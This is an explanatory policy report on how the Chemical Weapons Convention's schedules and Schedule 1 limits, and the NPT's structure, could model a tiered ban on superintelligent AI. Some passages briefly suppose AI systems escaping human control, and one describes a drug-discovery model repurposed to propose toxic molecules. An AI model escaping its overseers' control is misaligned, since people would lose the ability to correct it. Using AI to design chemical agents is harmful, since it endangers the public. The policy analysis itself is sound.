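# The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as Models for Tiered AI Bans

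## What a tiered ban is and what an AI version would have to limit

A tiered ban prohibits one category of activity outright and allows lesser, related activities under graded conditions. Two treaties have worked this way for decades. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) outlaws chemical weapons but allows the chemical industry to operate, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) forbids nearly every country from building nuclear weapons but allows those countries to run reactors. Some people who want governments to outlaw artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, have borrowed from these treaties because they hope to prevent ASI without losing other useful AI.

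A tiered ban prohibits a central activity, with no permits available, but allows the activities around it. A total ban is simpler. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not yet entered into force, prohibits every nuclear explosion, whatever its size or purpose. Ordinary licensing allows the activity itself to anyone who qualifies, as when a government gives a driving licence to everyone who passes the test. Both the CWC and the NPT make the surrounding activities a right. Article VI of the CWC, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site carries under the title *Activities Not Prohibited Under This Convention*, gives each party a right to make and use toxic chemicals for any purpose that the convention does not prohibit. Article IV of the NPT does much the same for nuclear energy. Both treaties also require that inspection avoid "hampering the economic or technological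 development" of the parties.

A complete tiered ban has four parts:

- The banned core is the thing that no one under the ban may make or hold.
- The capped exception lets a few people handle small amounts of the core material itself, for research or for defence against it.
- The declared and inspected middle takes in work that has ordinary uses but would give a party a head start towards the core. A state reports this work to an inspecting body in a formal declaration, and inspectors come to look.
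- The free remainder is everything else, which nobody has to report.

Chemistry has examples of each. A shell full of nerve agent falls in the core, while a few grams of the same agent in a laboratory that tests gas masks fall under the capped exception. A factory that makes phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War, as an ingredient for plastics falls in the middle tier. The hydrochloric acid in a school cupboard falls in the free remainder. Nerve agent appears twice because its place depends on amount and purpose.

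A tiered ban protects anyone only if getting from permitted work to what is banned takes long enough for others to notice and respond. Arms control specialists call that interval breakout time. If it is short, a government can obey every rule until it decides to break the ban, and others would have too little time to respond.

### The two treaties

The CWC opened for signature on 13 January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. It has 193 parties, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American research group. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have never signed. The treaty created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which receives states' declarations and inspects the sites they declare. A party that suspects another of a violation can also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit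 to any site, declared or not. The convention defines chemical weapons unusually broadly. Under Article II, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Three lists, called schedules, determine how closely the OPCW monitors particular chemicals. In July 2023 the United States finished destroying its stockpile, and the OPCW confirmed that this was the last of the stockpiles that states had declared, which excludes any that governments have hidden.

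The NPT, a generation older, opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970. Its parties extended it indefinitely on 11 May 1995 and now number 191, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Treaty on the Non-proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (Non-Proliferation Treaty or NPT)*. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. The treaty relies on an inspectorate that already existed, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which dates from 1957. The IAEA applies safeguards, a system of accounting, seals, cameras and inspections, to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Inspectors report to a board of 35 countries, which can refer a case to the UN Security Council, and only the Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). A party may leave on three months' notice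 if it judges that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Members of Iran's parliament were debating withdrawal in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

The treaties differ most in whom they bind. Under the English text published by Japan's trade ministry (METI), each party to the CWC promises "never under any circumstances" to develop, hold or use chemical weapons. The United States and Malta make the same promise, and the states that owned stockpiles had to destroy them. The NPT sorts its members into two classes by date. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom,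 France and China meet that definition. They promise not to pass their weapons on or help others get them. All other parties promise not to acquire any, and only they must accept safeguards.

In return, the five have obligations of their own, though little of what they promised can be enforced. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline. Diplomats call this exchange the Grand Bargain. The American and Russian arsenals shrank from a peak above 60,000 weapons in the mid-1980s to about 8,000 in 2020, according to nonproliferation-elearning.eu's teaching text *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, but many of the states without weapons think the five have neglected their side of the deal. In May 2026 the parties' review conference closed without a consensus document for the third time running, according to the United Nations'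 *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The last attempt at agreement failed because of a dispute over Iran. Afterwards Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, warned the nuclear-weapon states not to assume that others would keep their promises while the five neglected their own.

An ASI treaty would start from a more equal position than either the Chemical Weapons Convention or the Non-Proliferation Treaty did. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the ban could bind every party alike from its first day and no one would have to disarm. Inequality could easily return below the level of superintelligence, however, because a few countries and companies own most of the machinery for building advanced AI, and a rule that froze everyone in place would preserve their lead.

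### A common form in arms control

Treaties have long combined prohibitions with lesser restrictions. Laura Bruun, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, surveyed the precedents on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) for states negotiating over autonomous weapons. She lists seven instruments with two tiers, and the NPT is not among them. The seven are the Biological Weapons Convention, the CWC, the conventions on cluster munitions and on anti-personnel mines, and three protocols to a 1980 convention on conventional weapons, which cover mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

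Her two tiers are looser than the four parts of a tiered ban. Most of the restrictions she describes govern conduct in war, such as where an army may lay mines and how it must mark and fence them. They do not set up a middle tier that states must declare and inspectors check. Even the Biological Weapons Convention, the CWC's closest relative, has no formal inspection process. Wasil and colleagues recount that, without one, the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme in breach of the convention, and the world learned of it from defectors. So the list shows that states readily agree to rules in two tiers, but it is much weaker evidence that they will agree to have the lower tier checked.

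Bruun also finds that past prohibitions do not always rest on a clearly defined class of weapon. Some rest on a physical description, some on a function (a mine that goes off when a person comes near), some on an effect, such as permanent blindness, and some on a use, such as dropping incendiary bombs among civilians. Negotiators who cannot agree on what superintelligence is could therefore try basing a ban on one of these instead.

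She also finds that, in the protocols on conventional weapons, outright bans fell mainly on weapons that no military wanted. This is discouraging for a ban on superintelligence, which several of the largest AI companies have named as their goal. The CWC is the best counterexample, because the United States and Russia both signed it while they still held large stocks of chemical weapons, which had killed on a huge scale.

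### What there is to limit in AI

Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that bills in the United States and the United Kingdom would ban superintelligence, and he attributes the interest in a ban to growing fear of systems that escape human control. More than 70 British MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham's government to support a ban proposed by Alex Sobel, an MP. The government answered that this was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

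The campaigners' central claim is that AI could wipe out humanity. ControlAI's campaign page, *Superintelligent AI*, cites "top experts" for this view and for the view that the risk is on a par with nuclear war, and proposes prohibiting superintelligence to prevent it. The comparison with nuclear war is a judgement that no one has a way to measure. Andrea Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

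Even if the judgement is right, it gives no reason to ban a program that translates letters or reads X-rays, because the danger lies in systems that can outthink the people who are supposed to control them. There is also a political reason to spare ordinary AI, since a government gives up far less by renouncing a machine that does not exist than by switching off software that its hospitals and offices use every day. But both kinds of AI come out of the same process. A nerve agent and a fertiliser are different molecules, whereas a superintelligence might differ from its harmless predecessor mainly in the scale of the work that went into it.

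That process begins with training. A current AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, which start out random. A training program feeds the model a piece of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of words. Later training rewards the model for solving problems or giving answers that people like.

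Engineers measure the effort in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication, and the total for a model is its training compute. A common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens),

where a token is a word or a piece of one. A model with 70 billion weights that trains on 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about six times the level above which a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, would ban training altogether.

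Arithmetic on this scale needs special chips, such as the H100, which the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. People who compare stocks of different chips often convert them into H100-equivalents. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations per second in the number format common in training, and in practice a training run might get 40 per cent of that speed. At that rate, one H100 would need about 500 years for the example above, and 10,000 of them would need 18 days. That many chips have to be close together in a data centre, a building with fast cabling, heavy cooling and, for 10,000 chips, well over ten megawatts of electricity.

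A trained model is a file. The 70 billion weights in the example take up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick, and anyone who copies the file has the model without having paid for the training. Running the trained model is called inference. It requires roughly two operations per weight for each token, so a thousand-token answer takes about 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP, and the training run used as much computation as 45 billion such answers. Inference still matters to a ban because many models give better answers when they can compute for longer before replying, and because a data centre that trained one model can then run many copies of it.

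An AI treaty could therefore limit training runs, who may hold the weights, inference, or the chips and data centres that the others depend on. The chips and data centres look most like what chemical and nuclear inspectors visit. But the campaigners want to ban an ability, which in Bruun's scheme is closest to a function, while a cap on training compute is closer to a physical description. Using a compute cap to ban an ability assumes that the ability increases with training compute.

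### Four questions for every case

Wasil and colleagues compared five security agreements on their purpose, the powers of their oversight bodies, how those bodies make decisions, and cases where states had failed to comply. Tiered bans call for slightly different questions: what does the rule ban, what does it still allow and in what amounts, how does anyone check the allowed part, and how have states abused it? The answers to the first two are in the treaty texts. Answering the third also requires inspectors' manuals and budgets, and answering the fourth requires a historical record. The AI proposals have no such record, so for them the fourth question becomes how a party could cheat.

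## How the Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals by purpose and by schedule

The CWC bans chemical weapons through a rule about purpose, which lawyers call the general purpose criterion, rather than through a list of banned chemicals. A ban on only the known poison gases would have been out of date as soon as somebody invented another. The treaty's lists determine which chemicals inspectors watch, and how closely.

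### A ban defined by purpose

Article II, as the OPCW publishes it, treats every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention" and held in types and quantities consistent with those purposes. A toxic chemical is any chemical whose action on living processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals, whatever its origin. The same rule covers precursors, which are chemicals that react at any stage in making a toxic chemical. Read literally, the definition includes bleach, nicotine and weedkiller, but the exception covers nearly all of the world's supply.

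The exception covers four kinds of purpose:

- industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful work
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons, such as testing gas masks
- military uses that do not depend on poisoning anyone, such as burning a toxic rocket fuel
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control

Under the convention, the same chemical can be legal for one purpose and banned for another. Police may use tear gas on a rioting crowd, but armies may not use it as a method of warfare. The law enforcement exception has caused disputes because Article II does not specify which other chemicals police may use. In 2021 the parties voted, over Russian opposition, to declare that the exception does not cover spraying people with drugs that act on the central nervous system.

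The Convention's wording on types and quantities lets inspectors check what a government holds, since they cannot inspect its intentions directly. A government that holds forty tonnes of nerve agent has a chemical weapon even if it claims to be testing gas masks, because no mask test needs that much.

Chlorine is the standard example of a chemical that is on none of the treaty's schedules but still falls under its ban. Waterworks disinfect drinking water with it, and factories use it to make plastics. It was the first gas to kill soldiers on a large scale in the First World War, and attackers used it again in Syria's civil war. Chemistry World points out that its use in Syria broke the treaty even though chlorine is unlisted. A waterworks can lawfully keep a cylinder of chlorine because the treaty treats it as a chemical weapon only when somebody acquires it for a prohibited purpose, such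 as dropping it on a town.

But routine inspections don't track chlorine from the factory to the helicopter that drops it, so enforcement came only after the attacks. OPCW investigators have attributed several chlorine attacks to the Assad government's air force, each time years after the event. According to the French Foreign Ministry's *International Partnership against impunity for the use of chemical weapons* (2026), they published their fifth report on 21 January 2026, more than a year after that government fell.

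A purpose rule would be less effective against superintelligence than against chemical weapons. Someone who stocks chlorine breaks the rule if they intend to poison people with it, but many of those who want to ban superintelligence fear a system that escapes the control of well-meaning people. A laboratory could build such a system for medical research, qualify for a peaceful-purposes exception, and still cause a disaster. An AI treaty modelled on Article II would therefore have to drop that exception for the systems it bans outright, though it could keep a purpose test for related work.

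### What the schedules do

The three schedules are in the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*. Each lists toxic chemicals in part A and precursors in part B. A chemical's schedule determines whether a state must declare the plants that make it, how much a plant can make before that duty applies, and how often inspectors visit. The annex states that "these Schedules do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons."

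Press reports often blur the distinction between banned purposes and scheduled chemicals. TribLive's *Chemical weapons watchdog adds Novichok to banned list* described Schedule 1 as a list of banned substances and named sarin, ricin and sulfur mustard among them. All three are on Schedule 1, but using them to poison someone would be just as illegal if they were not.

The Annex also has guidelines for deciding which schedule a chemical belongs on. Schedule 1 is for chemicals that have been developed, made, stockpiled or used as weapons, or that pose a high risk for another reason, such as extreme toxicity, a structure close to that of an agent already on the schedule, or a role in the last step of making such an agent. Negotiators must also consider whether the chemical has "little or no use" for permitted purposes. Schedule 2 is for chemicals that pose a significant risk, because they are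 toxic or important in making other scheduled chemicals, and that industry does not produce in large commercial quantities. The criteria for Schedule 3 also include a history as a weapon, toxicity and importance as an ingredient, but industry may produce these chemicals in large commercial quantities.

| List | Danger | Permitted use | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | "high risk"; toxic enough that it "would" serve as a weapon | little or none | sarin, a nerve agent |
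| Schedule 2 | "significant risk"; "could" serve as a weapon | some, but not in large commercial quantities | thiodiglycol, a solvent in inks and dyes |
| Schedule 3 | "a risk"; "might" serve as a weapon | may be large | phosgene, an ingredient of plastics |
| None | anything from harmless to lethal | any | chlorine |

The Convention schedules a chemical according to how dangerous it is and how much of it the world needs for ordinary purposes. The drafters used weaker verbs for less dangerous chemicals, moving from properties that "would" enable use as a weapon to those that "could" or "might", but the size of the legitimate use matters at least as much. Historians think phosgene caused most of the gas deaths of the First World War, and on danger alone it could arguably join sulfur mustard on Schedule 1. It is on Schedule 3 because manufacturers use it in enormous quantities, and treating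 it like sarin would put a whole industry under the treaty's strictest controls.

Chlorine is not on Schedule 3, although it seems to fit the guidelines exactly, since it has a history as a weapon and industry makes vast amounts of it. The guidelines only set out what negotiators must consider and do not require them to list any chemical. Chlorine was probably left out because it is so common. This is a defensible way to use a small inspectorate's time, but it leaves some of the easiest poisons to obtain among the least watched. Danger and commercial use would be harder to separate in AI, because the most capable models are also the ones that companies most want to sell.

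Article II applies the same two variables to unlisted chemicals when it defines a chemical weapons production facility, which a state must declare and shut down. The definition covers any facility designed, built or used since the start of 1946 to make Schedule 1 chemicals, or any other chemical that could be used as a weapon and has no permitted use above one tonne a year in that country. It has exceptions for small plants and unavoidable by-products. A state that once ran a full-scale factory for a secret chemical agent therefore has to declare it, even if nobody abroad has heard of the agent.

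### How the lists change

Amending the body of the convention is very hard. Under *Article XV Amendments*, a third of the parties must support holding a conference. A majority of all parties must then vote in favour, with none against, and every state that voted yes must ratify the amendment.

Changes to the schedules follow an easier procedure with deadlines. Any party can propose a change, and the OPCW's Director-General has 60 days to evaluate it. The Executive Council of 41 governments must make a recommendation within 90 days. The parties then have another 90 days to object. If none does, the recommendation stands, and an approved change normally takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies the parties. If any party objects, the question goes to the next annual conference of all parties, which can decide by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus.

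The schedules did not change for more than twenty years after the treaty took effect, although several governments knew of a serious gap in them. From the 1970s the Soviet Union had secretly developed a group of nerve agents known as Novichoks. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) reports that Western governments knew about these agents by the 1990s but kept them out of the treaty negotiations, for fear of exposing intelligence sources and advertising a new class of poison. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, published the agents' structures in a book in 2009, but they were still not added to the schedules.

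On 4 March 2018 an attacker in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent who had defected to Britain. Skripal, his daughter and two police officers fell ill. In late June Charlie Rowley, who lived in nearby Amesbury, found a discarded perfume bottle containing the poison. On 30 June his partner, Dawn Sturgess, sprayed it on her wrists and later died. Britain charged two Russian intelligence officers with the attack, and Russia denied any involvement.

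The United States, Canada and the Netherlands then proposed adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1, according to the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). Each entry describes a molecular core and the parts of it that may vary, so it covers a great many compounds and a chemist cannot evade it by slightly altering a molecule. Russia made a rival proposal with five items. Two overlapped with the families in the first proposal, and a third was one further Novichok. The fourth consisted of carbamates, a different class of nerve agent that the United States had researched during the Cold War but never turned into weapons. OPCW staff judged that the last item, another group of suspected Novichoks, did not meet the guidelines for Schedule 1.

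| Step | US, Canadian and Dutch proposal | Russian proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | 16 October 2018 | 29 November 2018 |
| Executive Council | recommended it, 14 January 2019 | declined to recommend it, 25 February 2019 |
| Objection | Russia, 9 April 2019 | Burundi, 9 April 2019 |
| Revision | none | September 2019 |
| Adoption | 27 November 2019 | 27 November 2019 |
| Entry into force | 7 June 2020 | 7 June 2020 |

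Burundi objected to the Council's decision on the Russian proposal on the same day that Russia objected to the decision on the proposal from three Western states (CBW Events, 2019). Both proposals therefore went to the full conference. Russia offered to merge them, but the Western sponsors refused. After talks among the four governments, Russia dropped the last item from its proposal, leaving the four listed in the OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). The conference adopted both proposals by consensus (OPCW, *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions*, 2019).

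The Western amendment entered into force 600 days after submission and 27 months after the attack in Salisbury. Without Russia's objection, the deadlines in Article XV would have brought it into force roughly eight months earlier, around October 2019. The longer delay came before the proposal, because governments that had known about Novichoks since the 1990s did not try to list them until after the attack.

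After the listing, states had to declare the facilities where they worked with the new Schedule 1 chemicals, except laboratories making very small amounts for research or medicine, and report their plans for each coming year. The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) covers these duties. They did not apply to facilities that a state had already dismantled. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that in April 2018, a month after Britain accused it, Russia announced the demolition of the centre at Shikhany where former Soviet scientists say the Novichoks originated. If the demolition was complete by June 2020, Russia had nothing to declare there under the new entries.

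### Whether the lists can keep up

A weakness of lists is that chemists can invent new agents before the lists are updated. Even the 2019 amendment left gaps. Costanzi and Koblentz noted within months that one new entry covers a single compound and omits related ones, that another Novichok family from Mirzayanov's book is still missing, and that many carbamate agents fall outside the new wording. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation has since publicised an article Koblentz co-wrote on the uneven coverage of Novichoks and their precursors. In August 2020, about ten weeks after the new entries took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a Novichok. In October, the OPCW reported that the poison resembled the newly listed chemicals but was not on any schedule.

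AI may make the gaps easier to find. A working group of 15 experts studied the question for the OPCW during 2025. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warns that thousands of potential relatives of known agents may be similarly lethal and fall outside current controls, and that AI models can search through them systematically. It cites a 2022 experiment in which researchers adjusted a commercial drug-discovery model and obtained tens of thousands of molecules that the model predicted to be highly toxic, some of them related to known chemical weapons. The experiment is evidence only about design, because the researchers never made the molecules and predictions of toxicity can be wrong.

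The group is also concerned that software for planning how to make chemicals could suggest routes to known agents from unscheduled ingredients, bypassing the parts of the schedules that cover precursors. Remote laboratories, where robots carry out experiments that customers order over the internet, could also make it less useful to monitor who buys chemicals and equipment.

The OPCW group's main response, one of its 16 recommendations, is that OPCW staff explore using AI to map the chemicals around known agents and look for unlisted ingredients that could be used to make them. The group thinks such predictions could help identify candidates for future amendments. It also recommends keeping a list of companies that offer chemical-planning software, with special attention to products that anyone can use without an identity check, and drawing up warning signs of misuse.

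None of the 16 proposes rewriting the schedules. The group's brief was scientific, and Hotchkiss and Mousannif (2026), in *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, leave political decisions to the Director-General and the member states. The group acknowledges that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. Korczynski (2026), in *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski, Deputy Permanent Representative of Germany*, welcomed the report and a new post for an AI adviser at the OPCW. A map of unlisted nerve agents would also be useful to poisoners, so its owners would have to guard it closely. A similar fear of misuse helped keep Novichoks out of the original schedules.

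The purpose rule already covers new agents, which is the usual reply to the objection. Costanzi and Koblentz make this argument about Novichoks, whose use as weapons was illegal long before they were added to the schedules. They are right about the law, and no chemist or AI model can design a poison that escapes the ban by being new. But routine inspections only go to sites that states have declared, mostly because they handle scheduled chemicals, although some larger plants that make unlisted organic chemicals are also inspected. A small laboratory making an unlisted agent would not appear in those declarations, so other governments would have to learn about it from spies, defectors or victims and then request a challenge inspection.

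An AI treaty that only limited training compute would lack even the legal backstop. If a method using less compute than the limit produced the same dangerous ability, using it would be lawful until the parties lowered the limit. Adding the Novichoks to the Convention's schedules took 600 days, even though no government was defending their use.

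## The small quantities of banned agents that Schedule 1 allows

A government that has joined the CWC may still make sarin, but only in small amounts and for one of four purposes. The same conditions apply to every chemical on Schedule 1, the list for agents with a history as weapons or a high risk of becoming them. The conditions are in Part VI of the Verification Annex, which contains the treaty's inspection rules. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* has the full text.

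### Four purposes and one tonne

The four purposes are research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and protection against chemical weapons. Part VI is stricter than Article II, which also allows toxic chemicals in general to be used for industry, farming and policing. Factories may not use sarin as an industrial ingredient and police forces may not keep it, even in small quantities.

A state may hold Schedule 1 chemicals only in types and amounts that "can be justified for such purposes", so one that needs 5 kilograms for its mask tests may hold about 5 kilograms. Whatever its needs, a state may never hold more than one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals combined. It also may not acquire more than one tonne in a year, whether it makes them, imports them or takes them from old weapons stocks. A state that has acquired and used a full tonne by March therefore cannot make more that year.

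A tonne is small compared with the old arsenals. The OPCW (2025) reports that eight states declared about 70,500 tonnes of the most dangerous category of chemical weapons and destroyed all but 2.9 tonnes, which they withdrew for permitted purposes. If each of the treaty's 193 parties held a tonne, the total would be under 0.3 per cent of what those eight declared. But a tonne could still kill many people. In 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway with a few litres of impure sarin.

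### Where a state may make them

Part VI also limits where the agents may be made and with what equipment. Any production above 10 kilograms a year must take place at one plant per country, called the single small-scale facility. Each of its reaction vessels may hold at most 100 litres, and those larger than 5 litres may hold at most 500 litres in total. The plant must produce in batches, because a continuous production line could make far more with the same equipment.

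An inspector can measure a vessel in minutes but can't directly measure last year's production. The vessel limits alone don't keep a plant below one tonne. Five full vessels of a liquid as dense as water hold half a tonne, so in theory a third batch would exceed the ceiling, although in practice the agent would be only part of what is in each vessel. Inspectors therefore also check how much the plant has made. Article II, as published by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, exempts this one plant from the definition of a chemical weapons production facility.

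Smaller amounts may come from other places:

| Place | Purpose | Limit | Number per state | Declared and inspected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single small-scale facility | any of the four | one tonne, plus the vessel limits | one | yes |
| Other protective facility | protection | 10 kg a year | one | yes |
| Other research, medical or pharmaceutical facility | research, medicine, pharmaceuticals | more than 100 g and up to 10 kg a year | no limit | yes |
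| Small laboratory | research, medicine, pharmaceuticals | less than 100 g a year | no limit | no |

A laboratory that makes exactly 100 grams fits neither of the last two rows, presumably through an oversight in the drafting.

Small laboratories lose their exemption if they make agents for protective purposes. A university chemist may make one gram of sarin to study how it blocks an enzyme without declaring it to the OPCW, but a defence contractor who makes the same amount to test a mask filter must do so in a declared facility. The drafters probably singled out protective work because it is the closest to weapons work. But the distinction depends on the laboratory's stated purpose, and research on an enzyme can easily turn into research on an antidote.

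The exemption also means that the OPCW doesn't know how many small laboratories there are, though national governments can know more. In 2025 Britain licensed 11 organisations to work with Schedule 1 chemicals for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals, including two that could produce them, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). Only one British organisation filed a Schedule 1 declaration that year. Licences also help a government keep the national total under a tonne, because the small laboratories count towards it. Canada has written the one-tonne limit into its regulations, which the Department of Justice Canada publishes.

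### What a state reports and what inspectors check

A state must tell the OPCW about a new facility at least 180 days before work begins. For its single small-scale facility, the state sends the precise location, a detailed technical description, an inventory of equipment and detailed diagrams. For other declared facilities, it sends only the name, location and a technical description. Before either kind opens, the state and the OPCW must sign a facility agreement that settles how inspections will work. The state must also give 180 days' notice of any later changes to the facility.

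After that the state files two declarations a year for each facility. The first, due at least 90 days before the year starts, forecasts which chemicals the facility will make, how much and why. The second, due within 90 days after the year ends, reports what the facility made, used, received, shipped and stored, and which scheduled ingredients went into the production. Inspectors can compare the two, and a plant that forecast 2 kilograms and made 9 would have to explain the difference.

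Most states file on time. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 24 states that sent forecasts for 2026, including the United States, China, India, Iran and Pakistan. Belgium, Finland and Serbia missed the 2 October 2025 deadline by between eleven days and five weeks. Russia is not on the list. Perhaps no Russian facility makes enough to declare, but this cannot be confirmed from the list because it relies on what governments report about themselves.

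At the end of 2024 there were 28 declared Schedule 1 facilities in 24 states, and the OPCW inspected 11 of them that year. Those inspections took 229 inspector-days, or about 21 each. Part VI ties the number and length of inspections to the risk that a facility poses, so there is no fixed interval between them. The OPCW has inspected Britain's facility, at the Porton Down defence laboratory, every second year since 2013, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero.

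At the single small-scale facility, inspectors check the declared amounts and the one-tonne limit. At the other facilities, they check that the site makes only the Schedule 1 chemicals it declared, that the amounts fit the stated need, and that nobody has diverted any. Part VI also provides for monitoring instruments on site. If inspectors discover that a facility did undeclared Schedule 1 work in the previous year, they record an "issue requiring further attention" and ask the state to amend its declaration. The OPCW keeps the inspection file open until the amendment arrives. This mild response suits a clerical mistake better than a deliberate breach.

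Transfers between countries have their own rules, which apply to small laboratories as well:

- A state may send Schedule 1 chemicals only to another party to the convention, and only for the four purposes.
- The receiving state may not pass them on to a third.
- Both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before the shipment.
- Both must list the past year's transfers in an annual declaration, with the quantity, recipient and purpose of each.

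A laboratory in Israel or Egypt cannot lawfully buy a sample of sarin from one in France, because neither country is a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention. The sender and receiver both report each transfer, so the OPCW can compare their reports. For 2023, 17 states declared 29 transfers, and the OPCW found matching reports from both sides for 28 of them. With so few shipments, its staff can look into every mismatch.

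### One country with three sites

A hypothetical country that has never worked with Schedule 1 chemicals plans to start on 1 January 2028. Its defence ministry will make 20 kilograms of nerve agent a year to test masks and detectors. A hospital supplier will make 2 kilograms of a nitrogen mustard that doctors use in a gel to treat a rare skin cancer. A university laboratory will make 20 milligrams of saxitoxin, a natural poison, to study how nerves carry signals.

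The defence ministry needs a single small-scale facility, because 20 kilograms is over the limit for any other facility. The government must send the OPCW the facility's location, diagrams and equipment list by 5 July 2027, and its forecast for 2028 by 2 October 2027. It must also sign the facility agreement before the plant opens. Inspectors carry out an initial inspection to check the declared information, including the size of the vessels. By 31 March 2029, the government must report the plant's activities in 2028, including its production methods. It must also send the OPCW a separate yearly report on its programme for defence against chemical weapons, which the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) covers in its own section.

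The hospital supplier makes between 100 grams and 10 kilograms a year, so the same dates apply, but its description can be simpler and the government need not report how it makes the drug. Inspectors would check that the amount made fits the hospitals' need. If the hospitals bought only 500 grams a year, the inspectors would ask where the rest had gone. A supplier that made 80 grams a year would have none of these duties.

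Nobody has to report the university laboratory to the OPCW, though the country's own law may require a licence. If the laboratory wants to send 2 milligrams of saxitoxin to a research partner in Japan, both governments must notify the OPCW 30 days in advance. A Japanese hospital that wanted the same amount to test a patient could receive it without that wait, because the parties changed the rule in 1999.

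### The saxitoxin change

Certain algae produce saxitoxin, and people who eat shellfish that have fed on the algae can become paralysed and stop breathing. Laboratories use small amounts of the toxin in kits that test for this poisoning. Saxitoxin is on Schedule 1 because, according to the OPCW's *Saxitoxin Fact Sheet* (2014), the US Army studied it as a weapon in the 1950s and apparently loaded it into small darts for rifles. The United States proposed listing it in 1984. Some negotiators thought it belonged on Schedule 2, where the controls are lighter, but in 1992 the negotiators agreed on Schedule 1.

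Makers of saxitoxin test kits and the laboratories that used them then had to follow the same transfer rules that applied to nerve agents. A laboratory that urgently needed a reference sample after a toxic bloom off its coast could have to wait a month. In September 1998 the OPCW held a seminar on who needed saxitoxin and how the transfer rules were affecting them. Thirty-seven government experts and scientists from 22 countries attended, including some from health ministries.

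The parties responded with a narrow exception. For transfers of 5 milligrams or less of saxitoxin for medical or diagnostic purposes, governments may notify the OPCW as late as the time of transfer. The other rules still apply, including the ban on re-exporting the toxin to a third country, so a firm cannot import saxitoxin, pack it into kits and export them. The change took effect on 31 October 1999, two and a half years after the convention did. Finland was the first state to report that it had amended its law to match, according to the OPCW's *Amendments to National Implementing Legislation* (2000).

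Five milligrams of saxitoxin can kill. The OPCW notes that adults have died after swallowing as little as half a milligram. But that amount is useless to an army, and saxitoxin is very hard to obtain in quantity. In one experiment, researchers processed about 8 tonnes of clams to get one gram. The parties gave up a month's warning of shipments that could hardly matter in a war, and patients and fisheries got faster tests.

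National rules have followed, often requiring earlier notice than the treaty does so that officials have time to notify The Hague. American importers must normally give their government 45 days' notice of a Schedule 1 shipment but only 3 days' notice for these small amounts of saxitoxin, according to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. Singapore asks for 45 days and 5 days, according to Singapore Customs' *Advanced Notification on Transfer of Schedule 1 Chemicals*. The UK government (2025) can exempt shellfish testing from licensing. Canada's regulations, as published by the Department of Justice Canada, let people possess mussels and algae that contain saxitoxin without a licence, as long as nobody extracts it.

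### The argument over defensive research

States wanted the exception because they thought they might still face chemical attacks. Some countries would stay outside the treaty, and others might cheat. Engineers can do much of their testing with safer substitutes, but a filter that stops the substitute may let the real agent through. A detector has to respond to nerve agent but not to pesticides or exhaust fumes, so its makers need some of the agent to calibrate it. Researchers developing antidotes have to show that the antidotes work against the agent itself, usually in animals.

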